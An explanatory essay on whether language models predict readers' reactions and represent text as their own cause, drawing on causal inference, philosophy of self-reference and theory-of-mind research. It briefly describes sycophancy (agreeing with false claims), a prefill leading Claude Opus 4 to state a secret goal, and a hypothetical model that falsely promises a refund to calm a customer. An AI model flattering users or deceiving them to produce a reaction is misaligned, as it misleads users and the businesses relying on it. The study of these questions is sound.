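# Predicting readers' reactions and attributing them to one's own text: what language models represent

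## Forecasting a reader's reaction and seeing oneself as its cause

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in small pieces by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They can often predict how people will respond to a piece of writing, for instance whether a joke will offend or a sales letter will work. It is less clear whether a model that makes such a prediction represents the text as its own contribution to the reader's response or has only learned how readers behave.

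Suppose a furniture shop uses a language model to help answer complaints. A customer writes that her table has arrived with a split leg, that this is the second broken table, and that nobody picks up the phone. The model drafts an apology that admits the fault, offers a collection date and makes no excuses about call volumes. Someone at the shop asks the model how the customer will react, and it correctly predicts that she will calm down.

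A *reader forecast* is a prediction of how a reader will respond to a given text. It could rest on nothing more than a *general reader model*, which is knowledge of how readers respond to texts, regardless of who wrote them. For example, a language model could learn from complaint forums, novels and customer-service manuals that people with a complaint mostly calm down after a prompt apology that admits fault. It would then make the same forecast whether the apology was written by itself or by a shop owner.

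An *interventional forecast* is harder to make. It predicts what would happen if the shop sent this letter, rather than what usually follows letters like it. The two predictions can conflict. Suppose shops send their longest apologies to their angriest customers. Long apologies will then tend to precede bad reviews, and a model that had learned only this pattern would predict a bad review after a long letter. But sending this customer the long letter might still calm her more than the short one would. To predict that, the model has to separate the letter's effect from the reasons shops send such letters.

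Even so, a consultant who had never worked for the shop could read the draft and make the same interventional forecast. *Self-attribution of effects* adds the author: the model represents the customer's response as the result of a text that it has produced or is about to produce. Put in the first person, the content would be that this letter is mine and that my sending it would calm her. (If a clerk reads the draft and presses the button, the model's share is the writing and the clerk's is the sending. Self-attribution does not require the model to be the only cause.)

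Researchers can have a model forecast a reader's reaction without raising the question of who wrote the text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) reproduces prompts that tell the model to react in the first person as a citizen who has just seen a political advertisement, or as a city councillor who has heard a colleague's remark. The "I" in the answer refers to the reader, and nothing marks the advertisement as the model's own.

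*Authorship recognition*, telling text one has produced from text produced by others, is another separate ability. A model might recognize its apology among ten letters by the phrasing without predicting how it will affect the customer. It might also, while drafting the letter, represent it as its own and as something that will calm her, but fail to recognize it the next day, as often happens to people who write many letters.

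### How training and the chat format bear on the example

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model reads part of an existing document and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or fragment of a word. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the model reads the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to its last word and learns to give "way" a higher probability. A procedure called gradient descent improves the model's predictions by making many small adjustments to its parameters. To write new text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

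Predicting text well requires knowing a good deal about people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) include a short story completed by a base model, which has only been pretrained. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that producing the completion requires modelling what both characters believe and want. Predicting a forum thread in which a company apologises and a customer answers requires the same kind of modelling. Pretraining alone could therefore supply a general model of readers.

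Pretraining gives a model much less reason to represent the effects of its own outputs than to predict readers' reactions. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that nothing a model outputs during pretraining changes what it reads next, because the document already exists, including the reply to any apology in it. The paper argues that the model therefore has no incentive to model the consequences of its outputs or to recognise them as its own. This argument is about incentives, and it leaves open whether some such ability arises as a by-product.

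The second stage, *post-training*, uses examples, preferences or rewards to shape the model into an assistant. In a common version, people or other AI systems rate responses, and training makes highly rated ones more probable. If raters prefer the apology without the excuses, the model will write more apologies like it. The model's own writing now affects its training, but the ratings come from a rater rather than the woman with the broken table. Training may also instill only a habit of writing apologies that raters like, without the model predicting anyone's reaction as it writes. This would differ from *forecast-guided selection*, in which the model predicts how a reader would respond to each possible output and uses those predictions to choose one.

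Post-training also relies on a fixed layout for conversations, the *chat template*. A model takes in one long sequence of tokens, so developers need a way to show who is speaking. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) lists design choices such as how to represent speakers and which separators to put between their words. The usual roles are system, user and assistant. The system message holds standing instructions, such as the shop's refund policy. The user turns hold what a person types, and the assistant turns hold the model's answers. These roles are conventions, and the developers of the PLaMo 2 model considered giving instructions a higher-level role of their own. They decided instead to treat instructions as the user's words, with the material to work on as context.

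Post-training typically trains only the assistant's turns, as G. and Lindsey note. In *NeoHorse-1* (2026), a report on training a model to carry out tasks with tools, the model learns from recorded examples in which system instructions, user messages and tool results stay visible as context but receive no "prediction loss", so failures to predict them do not change the model's parameters. In the shop example, if the customer is chatting with the model directly, her reply arrives as a user turn. The model reads it, but this training does not teach the model to predict it. Post-training, which gives the model a role of its own, thus need not teach it anything about how people reply. Some developers do want a model to learn both to act and to predict the response. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) uses a chat format in which assistant turns hold the model's actions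 and user turns hold what the environment returns.

The assistant label does not reliably identify *on-policy text*, which is text that the model itself generated rather than text supplied to it. One reason is that someone else can write a *prefill*, the opening words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. The clerk could type "We are sorry you feel that way" at the start of the assistant's turn and let the model finish the letter. The template would then label the whole letter as the assistant's, though the model generated only the end. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a prefill made Claude Opus 4's answer begin with a worry about revealing a secret goal, and the model went on to supply such a goal (making paperclips). Conversely, when a user pastes the model's own letter into a user turn, the template labels text that the model generated as the user's.

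It is also unclear whether a model's "own" text belongs to the network or to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues distinguish the two, treating the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the network generates. On this view, the network might represent the Assistant's letter as calming the customer much as a novelist knows that a heroine's letter will win over her father. G. and Lindsey call this *simulation*. They contrast it with *enaction*, in which the model treats its outputs as actions that will influence its own later inputs, and only enaction comes close to self-attribution by the network.

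### Behaviour that looks like a grasp of effects

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from it. In the example, it would cover the customer's belief that the shop is ignoring her and her wish for someone to admit it. An onlooker can have this ability, so it is different from a grasp of the effects of one's own words, though the two can look alike because anyone who chooses words for a reader seems to need theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, call tests "spectatorial" when participants predict the outcome of situations they are not part of. They reserve *planning theory of mind* for using a causal understanding of another's mind to plan how to change it.

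*Persuasive capability* is the ability to change what people believe or do through text or conversation. Researchers typically measure it by asking people for their views before and after they talk with a model. Moore and colleagues explain that success might seem revealing because a good persuader plausibly has a causal model of the target and can ask "if I say X, what impact will that have on my target?" Because that question refers to the speaker, persuasion looks closer to self-attribution than a story about other people does. They also list ways to succeed without asking it, such as using memorised arguments, standard rhetoric or facts the target had not heard. The shop's apology might work for equally general reasons.

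*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. If the customer insists that the table's leg split because it is cheap pine, when the table is oak, a sycophantic reply agrees that it is pine. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, also count excessive validation as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists the different behaviors researchers measure, from agreeing with false claims to taking the user's side in a personal quarrel. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) adds that agreement and praise can each occur without the other.

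A model can be sycophantic, by the definition now popular, without predicting how the user will react. That definition, from Sharma and colleagues, requires only that a model's responses align with the user's beliefs over the truth. A model might meet it, for instance, because the people who rated its answers in training liked agreement, an origin that *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) mentions. An earlier description of AI sycophancy suggests more awareness of effects. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes Cotra's 2021 account of sycophants as people who "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", which gives them the aim of a human flatterer, who picks words for their effect on the listener. In a milder case, models sometimes shift their writing style towards the user's, as people do in conversation. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025)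 attributes this to pretraining, which favours text consistent in style with what came before, rather than to any communicative goal.

### Why authorship matters, and what to ask of a study

If a person wrote the apology, we would assume they wanted to help and believed the words would convey that. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether the same assumption holds for language models. The answer depends partly on self-attribution. On one theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A model that wanted the customer to be calm would then need beliefs about the effects of its own letters, not just about how customers generally react. The same would apply to "pleasing the user", which Goldstein and Levinstein suggest as a stable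 goal that might explain a model's varied behaviour. Theories that tie desire to pleasure or to judgments of goodness do not require such beliefs.

A model that writes the kind of apology shops usually write will keep doing so with a customer who hates apologies, but a model that chooses its words by their predicted effect may switch to whatever works. That could include falsely promising a refund.

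Two questions help in judging any study of this subject.

A test of whether a model sees itself as the cause of a reader's reaction depends on whether anything marked the text as the model's own. The mark could be the assistant role, a statement in the prompt, or the fact that the model had just generated the words, and a careful design varies these separately. An accurate forecast cannot replace such a mark. If the customer doesn't know who wrote the letter, she will react to the same words in the same way whoever wrote them, so a correct forecast need not change with authorship.

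In the example, the clerk asked for the prediction after the letter was finished, so the prediction could not have shaped the draft. Suppose instead that the shop's software generates five drafts, removes every trace of where they came from, asks the model how the customer would react to each, and sends the one with the best predicted reaction. The forecast then determines which letter she receives, even though the model may have judged all five as if someone else had written them.

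## What does and does not follow from an accurate forecast

The case for self-attribution can start from a single accurate prediction. A model correctly predicts that an apology will calm the customer who reads it, so it seems to represent what the apology would do to her. The model wrote the apology, so it seems to represent what its own words would do. And because its letters tend to calm people, it seems to choose its words for that purpose.

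None of these conclusions follows from the accuracy of the forecast alone.

### What follows a letter and what the letter causes

Suppose that a forecaster has studied a large collection of letters and the replies to them. Half the letters go between friends and half between strangers. Friends write warmly 80% of the time and strangers 20% of the time. Friends reply warmly to 90% of warm letters and 80% of cool ones, while strangers reply warmly to 40% of warm letters and 30% of cool ones. A collection of 1,000 letters then looks like this:

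| | Letters | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Warm letters between friends | 400 | 360 |
| Cool letters between friends | 100 | 80 |
| Warm letters between strangers | 100 | 40 |
| Cool letters between strangers | 400 | 120 |

The 500 warm letters drew 400 warm replies (80%), and the 500 cool letters drew 200 (40%). A forecaster that sees a letter's tone but not the relationship can do no better than predict these two rates, so its forecast is 40 percentage points higher for warm letters than for cool ones.

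Now suppose someone who doesn't know whether the recipient is a friend or a stranger decides to write warmly. This choice doesn't change which of the two the recipient is. If all 1,000 letters were warm, 450 friends and 200 strangers would reply warmly, or 65% of recipients. If all were cool, 400 friends and 150 strangers would reply warmly, or 55%. Writing warmly therefore raises the rate of warm replies by 10 percentage points. The other 30 points in the forecaster's gap arise because warm letters mostly go to friends, who usually reply warmly whatever the letter's tone.

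Statisticians call the first calculation *conditioning* and the second *intervening*, and they write "do" in front of whatever someone has set by choice:

P(warm reply | warm letter) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

P(warm reply | do(warm letter)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Both lines use the same reply rates for friends and strangers and differ only in the weights. Conditioning uses the share of friends among people who received warm letters, while intervening uses the share among all recipients. The relationship is a *confounder*, meaning it affects both the tone of the letter and the tone of the reply.

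Testing the forecaster on another million letters from the same collection would not expose the problem, because its forecasts for those letters would be right. The collection is also not enough to determine which calculation to use, because predicting the effect of a choice requires knowing what causes what. If warm letters had turned four in five recipients into friends, the table could look the same, and a person who chose to write warmly would get warm replies 80% of the time.

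A language model might know how a letter affects its recipient, because its training text includes information about causes in advice manuals, reports of experiments and people's explanations of why they wrote as they did. But a study cannot establish that the model knows this by testing its forecasts only on letters people happened to send. Researchers would have to choose which letter each recipient gets without regard to who the recipient is, for instance by tossing a coin.

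### When a model treats its own words as evidence

The same mistake can arise when a model generates text and then makes predictions from it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model then takes the expert's place without knowing where the prize is, it can only pick at random. But if it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was, it will predict success with certainty when its actual chance is one half.

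Suppose a language model happens to write a warm letter to someone it knows nothing about and then has to predict the reply. If it takes the warmth as evidence that the sender and recipient are friends, it will predict a warm reply with 80% probability when the right figure is 65%. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. They attribute this to the chatbot's earlier sentences about cheeseburgers, which are now part of the conversation and which it treats as evidence about the menu.

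They also ran a small simulation with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model had to imitate the expert without knowing which machine was best. They tested each way of treating the model's past choices in three runs of twenty rounds. When the model counted those choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of them, it picked the same bad machine nineteen times and won five rounds.

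The probabilities explain why the model kept choosing the same machine despite losing so often. The expert would be six times as likely to choose a machine if it were the best, so each time the model chooses a machine, it multiplies its odds that the machine is best by six. A round without a payout divides those odds by only three, so a losing round still doubles them. When the model ignored its own choices and learned only from the payouts, all three runs tried several machines and ended up mostly on the best one. Three runs only illustrate the argument, which rests on the probabilities. But a language model writing to someone who reveals little could get stuck in the same way, with each warm message it sends raising the probability it assigns to the reader being a friend.

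The difference between conditioning and intervening depends on what else the model can see. If it can see that the recipient is a friend, both give a 90% chance of a warm reply to a warm letter and 80% to a cool one. Partial information also reduces the difference. If earlier messages make it 95% likely that the recipient is a friend, conditioning puts the advantage of warmth at 18 points, down from 40 without them, while the real effect is still 10. A customer who has written three paragraphs about her table has likewise given the model a good deal of information. Ortega and colleagues also expect the error to be negligible where observations are informative enough.

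There is some evidence that sentences in a model's own voice influence what it does next. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added one sentence to an agent's written reasoning at 240 points. The sentence supported the agent's preferred move, supported the runner-up or named no move. Sentences supporting the runner-up shifted the agent's preference mainly through their content, and less so late in the reasoning. But the researchers supplied every added sentence, so the experiment does not test the argument about self-delusion, which would require comparing sentences the agent generated with sentences it was given.

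Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model not to make this mistake. The model acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done instead. Training adjusts the model towards the expert's choice, while the model's own choice stays in the history but is not treated as evidence about those facts. Recordings of experts are not enough in general, because once the model departs from a recording, nobody knows what the expert would have done next. Ortega and colleagues left that problem open. Their method also requires the model to treat a word it generated and the same word from a user as two different symbols, so a history of three yes-or-no symbols has 64 possible forms instead of 8. Some researchers argue that post-training already changes how language models treat their own text, a claim that depends on measurements inside the network.

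A model does not need a representation of itself to handle its own words correctly. It only has to represent that the tone of the letter did not depend on the relationship between the two people. The same calculation applies to a letter whose tone a clerk chose by tossing a coin. A model's own letter can also be real evidence of how the two people get on. If the model wrote it yesterday with the whole correspondence open and today sees only the letter, the letter's warmth suggests that they are friends.

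*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that in most cases predicting a capable expert doesn't produce an equally capable agent, although a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess by making them. The abstract calls one reason *predictor-policy incoherence*. As a model generates a series of actions, it implicitly predicts what sort of agent is producing them, and this prediction can act as a confounder. For example, a model might write the first letter of a long correspondence on the assumption that a clumsy writer will send the later ones, when it will be writing them itself.

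### Knowing that the letter is one's own

A model may get the causes right and correctly predict what would happen if the shop sent this letter, but still not represent the letter as its own. Philosophers often illustrate what is missing with an anecdote from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own trolley. As Ball recounts in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped circling and dealt with the sack only when he came to believe that *he* was making it.

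Perry concluded that a first-person belief can lead to different behaviour from a belief that is true in exactly the same circumstances but leaves out the "I". Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, gives a case in which the first-person belief is present from the start. A man at an airport hears an announcement calling John Perry to a gate counter, and he walks there. He must believe that he is John Perry, since otherwise the announcement would have given him no reason to move.

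As in the trail of sugar example, the model in the furniture shop could accept a forecast without realizing that it is about itself. Suppose the shop's software shows the model a list of open conversations with a forecast for each. In conversation 4417, where the model is the assistant, the forecast is that the assistant's stiff tone is about to lose the customer. The model could accept this forecast, and even give sound advice about what that assistant should do, while continuing in the same stiff tone. A longer description wouldn't necessarily help. Adding that the assistant's last message began with an apology for a table leg would change nothing unless the model took that message to be its own.

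David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) presents an extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis argued that each god could know all this and still not know which of the two he was. He therefore proposed treating belief as ascribing properties to oneself. On this account, when the god on the tallest mountain finds out who he is, he comes to ascribe to himself the property of throwing manna, without learning a further fact about the world.

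If Lewis is right, no improvement in forecasting could amount to self-attribution. A model could correctly predict the effect of every letter in the world, including its own, and its predictions still would not identify which letter it was writing. Most philosophers accept something like this conclusion, although Ball names Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Millikan among the few notable dissenters. Millikan thought that thoughts about oneself are special because of how they connect to one's actions, not because of any resemblance to the word "I".

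### Whether a system always needs a representation of itself

Perry himself later gave the best reason to doubt that first-person action always requires a first-person representation. *Thought without Representation* (1986) begins with him seeing a cup of coffee and reaching for it. To move his arm correctly, he needs to know where the cup is in relation to him, yet he doesn't appear in his own field of vision. Perry's answer was that his perception doesn't have to specify whose surroundings he is seeing, because they are always his own and the perception directly guides his own arm.

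Perry made the same point with an imaginary people, the Z-landers, who never travel or hear about other places. When a Z-lander sees rain, he says "it is raining", and his friends fetch their umbrellas. The remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but the Z-landers need no word or thought for Z-land because no other place comes up. Perry says their talk *concerns* Z-land but is not *about* it.

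One could build a forecaster on this pattern. Suppose that one component of the shop's software only predicts how the customer will react to the current draft, and that its predictions feed directly into the choice of the next sentence. The component processes only the system's own drafts, so it would have no use for a mark meaning "mine", and Lewis's problem of working out which letter is one's own would never come up. The system would still change course when it was about to upset the customer, as Perry did when he found the sack.

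Suppose a system chooses its words partly by predicting their effects on readers, but doesn't represent the text as its own. It does not self-attribute under the definition used here, though it would behave much as if it did. A researcher who searched it for an internal sign of authorship and found none therefore couldn't conclude that those predictions had no influence on its choice of words.

A general-purpose language model is not in this position, because people give it letters by many different writers and ask how readers will react. It also uses the same network to process the words it reads and the words it writes, and the chat template's labels don't reliably show which are which. It is like a Z-lander with a telephone, who hears about rain elsewhere and can no longer tell from "it is raining" whether to take an umbrella. To respond differently to forecasts about its own drafts, the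 model has to distinguish them from forecasts about other writers' drafts.

Part of the network might still work as Perry described. Some process could be active only while the model is writing an answer and use its predictions only to steer that answer. One way to look for such a process would be to insert another writer's half-finished letter into the model's answer. A process with no representation of authorship would steer that letter exactly as it would the model's own, just as a Z-lander who overheard a report of rain in another country would fetch his umbrella. A model that represented authorship could respond differently to the two letters. A study that shows a model only its own drafts can't distinguish these possibilities.

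### How text comes to suit its readers

So far, the forecast has been a prediction about a letter that already exists. The last step in the case for self-attribution concerns how the letters were written. It infers from the fact that a model's letters suit their readers that the model took the readers' reactions into account when writing them.

Training can produce suitable text without any forecast. In the letters example, suppose that developers have a model write to people whose relationship to the sender it can't see, and reward it whenever the reply is warm. Warm letters earn a reward 65% of the time and cool ones 55%, so training makes warm letters more probable. The model's tone didn't depend on who the recipient was, so the difference of 10 percentage points reflects the true effect of warmth. But the trained model may have learned only a habit of writing warmly. If asked how much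 warmth helps, it might well answer 40 points, based on patterns in its pretraining text.

A component outside the model can also choose which draft to send. When the shop's software picks the best of five drafts, a separate program could predict the customer's reactions. The model would then have made no forecast, and it would have written the same five drafts even if the software had sent the worst one. Some persuasion systems rank candidate replies this way, and their success comes from the whole system rather than from the model alone.

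A model's predictions of the reader's reaction shape what it writes only when the model itself uses them to choose between options. It might do this openly, by writing out several options and considering how the reader would react to each, or inside the network as it picks a word.

Frankish describes a scheme by Daniel Dennett that separates habits from forecasts in the same way. Dennett's *Darwinian* creatures respond to the world in ways fixed by natural selection. *Skinnerian* creatures learn by trial and error during their lives. *Popperian* creatures work out the likely consequences of an action before they take it, so they can discard a bad idea without trying it. A model trained to write warm letters has learned by something like trial and error, but its parameters are fixed by the time it writes to a customer. Frankish reports that the philosopher Anna Strasser suggested language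 models might count as Skinnerian during pretraining and as Darwinian creatures with "frozen intelligence" by the time they chat. A model that chose its letters by their predicted effects would be Popperian.

A model may forecast readers' reactions accurately and write well-judged letters without using the forecasts to write them. Both abilities could draw on the same general knowledge of readers, much as a person can explain grammar well and speak well without consulting the rules while talking. One way to test for a connection is to give the model a reader with unexpected reactions. Suppose a customer has explained that apologies enrage her and that she calms down when people tell her about their own broken furniture. A model with a fixed habit of apologising will still apologise, whereas one guided by its forecast should write about broken furniture. But a model could also pass this test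 through a more flexible habit of doing whatever people appear to ask for. Stronger evidence would come from altering the forecast inside the network, leaving the customer's message unchanged, and finding that the letter changed to match the new forecast.

### Borrowing an author's intentions

The text may also reflect someone else's intentions rather than the model's. The people who wrote the training text often chose their words for their effect on readers. A model that continues a letter in the style of an experienced complaints manager may reproduce wording that the manager would have chosen by thinking about the customer.

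Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes form approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text when they predict the next word. He also argues that these representations affect what the model writes, the way a person's intentions affect what they say.

Andreas trained a small language model on a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten claims by a single author. Some authors believed one set of claims, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. The articles did not state which type of author had written them. Halfway through an article, Andreas could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the model's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it produced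 that type's claims 89% of the time. He also cites a 2017 study by Radford and colleagues of a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in that network tracked whether a review was favourable, and forcing its value up or down made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

These experiments suggest how a model could produce an apology that reads as if someone meant it to soothe. An internal state could function as a manager's wish to calm the customer and steer the wording, but the wish would be part of a representation of a certain kind of author. Andreas denies that the toy model as a whole is an agent with communicative intentions, because the beliefs it expresses vary from one article to the next. The experiments are also about what an author believes or how an author feels about a product, and none of them tests for a representation of how the text will affect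 its reader. Andreas describes the evidence as covering narrow slices of belief and intention, and it comes from models that were small or early by today's standards.

His account also bears on the argument about self-delusion. Andreas notes that a language model starts a document with no commitment to any particular author and infers one from the words as they arrive, including those it has just generated. If it writes that a certain experiment is the best evidence for sentient rutabagas, it needs to continue as someone who believes in sentient rutabagas would. Ortega and colleagues treat this kind of inference from one's own words as a mistake, but whether it is one depends on what the model infers. Using its own words to infer what sort of author it is writing as keeps the document coherent, while using them to infer what is on the menu, or whether the customer is an old friend, gives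 it false beliefs about the world.

### What it would take to want the reaction

If a model picks words by their predicted effect, whether it *wants* that effect depends on what wanting is. Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), as quoted by Goldstein and Levinstein, defines desire and belief in terms of each other. Someone desires an outcome if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it in a world where their beliefs were true. Someone believes a claim if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where that claim and their other beliefs were true.

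Under this definition, a model that wanted the customer to be calm would apologise when it believed that apologies would calm her, and talk about broken chairs if it believed that would calm her instead. A model that apologises out of habit, whatever it believes, has no such disposition. The beliefs don't have to be true, so a model that wrote warmly because it overestimated the effect of warmth by 30 points could still want a warm reply. Stalnaker defines desire by what someone is disposed to do, which doesn't obviously require an internal state that stands for the model itself. The component that only predicts reactions to its own drafts might therefore qualify.

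Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have dispositions of this kind. One objection is that producing text is too limited a form of behaviour to support beliefs and desires. They reply that much of what people do is done through text, and that a person who acted only through text could still believe and want things. They cite a study of bargaining games by Mei and colleagues. In one game, a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder accepts or refuses it. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents are a more striking example, since they break a task into parts, run tests and revise the plan when something fails.

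Goldstein and Levinstein think other facts count against attributing desires to the agents. Users set the agents' goals, and an agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that post-training creates shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to interpret its behaviour as different ways of pursuing one goal. They consider the reply that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires, so that the instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. They conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether the agents have desires.

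Goldstein and Levinstein divide theories of mind into two groups, whose proponents would disagree about the shop's model even if they agreed on the result of every experiment. For *interpretationists* such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. On this view, reliably using forecasts to select replies that calm the customer might be all it takes to want her calm. If the model kept finding whatever would calm each new customer, however odd her tastes, an interpretationist would have little reason not to attribute that desire to it. *Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske also require an internal state that represents the relevant content and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They would want to find the forecast inside the network and see it guide the choice of words. Goldstein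 and Levinstein think the representationalist's question will eventually be easier to answer, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model, while the behavioural evidence is much more limited than it is for people.

Interpretationism also limits when we can attribute self-attribution to a model, because Dennett attached a rule of parsimony to his view. Frankish explains the rule with a thermostat. It can be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but we shouldn't credit it with beliefs about rooms or boilers, which it can't tell apart from other things. By the same rule, an interpretationist should not attribute the belief "my letter will calm her" when "letters like this calm people" predicts the model's behaviour equally well. The first-person version is justified only if the model treats forecasts about its own letters differently from forecasts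 about other people's, for instance by revising its own letter when it foresees trouble but only pointing out the trouble in someone else's. Where software outside the model picks the best of five drafts, the interpretationist also has to decide whose behaviour needs explaining, since the wish to calm the customer may belong to the shop's whole system and not to the language model in it.

Frankish takes the interpretationist approach and still concludes that chatbots don't want to affect anyone. He is willing to attribute beliefs to them. When ChatGPT answered a series of questions that depended on where Balzac got married, he found that he could predict its answers only by supposing that it believed the wedding took place in Berdychiv. But on the interpretationist approach, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he sees no need that a language model could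 meet by informing or comforting people. He compares a language model to a chess computer, which we can treat as wanting to play chess without supposing that it enjoys winning. In his view, a language model wants only to play what he calls the *chat game*, in which the player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation.

Philosophers call something a speaker does *by* saying something, such as convincing or alarming a listener, a *perlocutionary act*. Frankish holds that language models perform no perlocutionary acts, whatever effects their words have. On this view, the apology may calm the furniture shop's customer, but the model has not calmed her in the sense in which a person would have.

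Frankish's argument from needs is open to challenge on his own terms. For an interpretationist, attributing a desire is justified because it helps us predict behaviour. If we suppose that a model wants to make cooperative moves, we can predict that it will apologise politely, but not that it will drop the apology for a customer who hates apologies and, if honesty fails to calm her, promise a refund the shop doesn't offer. If a model did this reliably, we could predict its letters better by supposing that it wanted her to be calm than by supposing that it wanted to play the chat game. Frankish also says we credit people with more desires than the chat game would need because their talk fits into a great deal of other behaviour. He was writing about chatbots that only talked, but agents that edit files and run programs now have some of this other behaviour. He also offered his view only as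 a default until someone produced strong arguments against it.

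## Theory-of-mind tests that make the model a spectator

How a customer reacts to a letter depends on what she believes, including things the writer may know to be false. Psychologists use the *false-belief task*, a short story about a character who is wrong about something, to test whether people can take such beliefs into account. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks, and while he is away Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back to serve the wine, and the story breaks off partway through a sentence about where he thinks it is, which should end with "garage".

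A test-taker who tracked only the wine's location would answer "fridge". The correct answer is "garage", and reasoning to it requires keeping what David saw separate from what happened. A test-taker could also answer "garage" just because the story mentions it first, so researchers add a control version in which David is present when Marta moves the wine, and the correct answer becomes "fridge".

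Even a model that gets both versions right may not be reasoning about beliefs. Moore and colleagues point out that a simple rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, also gives both answers. They call predictive links of this kind *associative theory of mind*, and an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour *causal theory of mind*. The two would give different predictions if Marta left a note on the door saying where the wine was. A causal model predicts that the note will change David's belief and he will go to the fridge, whereas the rule still predicts that he will go to the garage, where he last saw the wine.

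### The early dispute

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. A 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, which he compared to the performance of three-and-a-half-year-old children. A January 2022 version solved 70%, about the level of six-year-olds.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small details in Kosinski's stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes it holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still put 95% on chocolate. It put 98% on chocolate when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another version, a friend has told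 Sam that the bag holds popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and Sam believes her friend. This resembles Marta's note, since someone's words should have changed Sam's mind, but the model put 97% on chocolate. Even an accidental extra space before one sentence reversed the model's preferred answer to a question about what Sam loves eating.

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely at 213 × 261, we suspect it has memorised answers and don't give it 99% for multiplication. He also rejected the dilemma Kosinski posed, that we must either credit the models with theory of mind or give up the tests we use on children. In Ullman's view, a test can be informative about people but not about machines, because we have other reasons to think people aren't matching patterns from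 thousands of similar stories.

Kosinski's later version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), was stricter. Each task now had a false-belief story, three closely matched controls in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, welcomed the controls but wanted more of them to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations, as researchers who study animals try to do.

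People did worse on altered stories than Ullman had assumed. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that both people and models answered ordinary false-belief items almost perfectly. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models again did badly, but a sample of 757 people also failed on half of the alterations. Failing an altered story is therefore weaker evidence against theory of mind than it first seemed. It might instead show that the test-taker didn't think through what a transparent box lets someone see.

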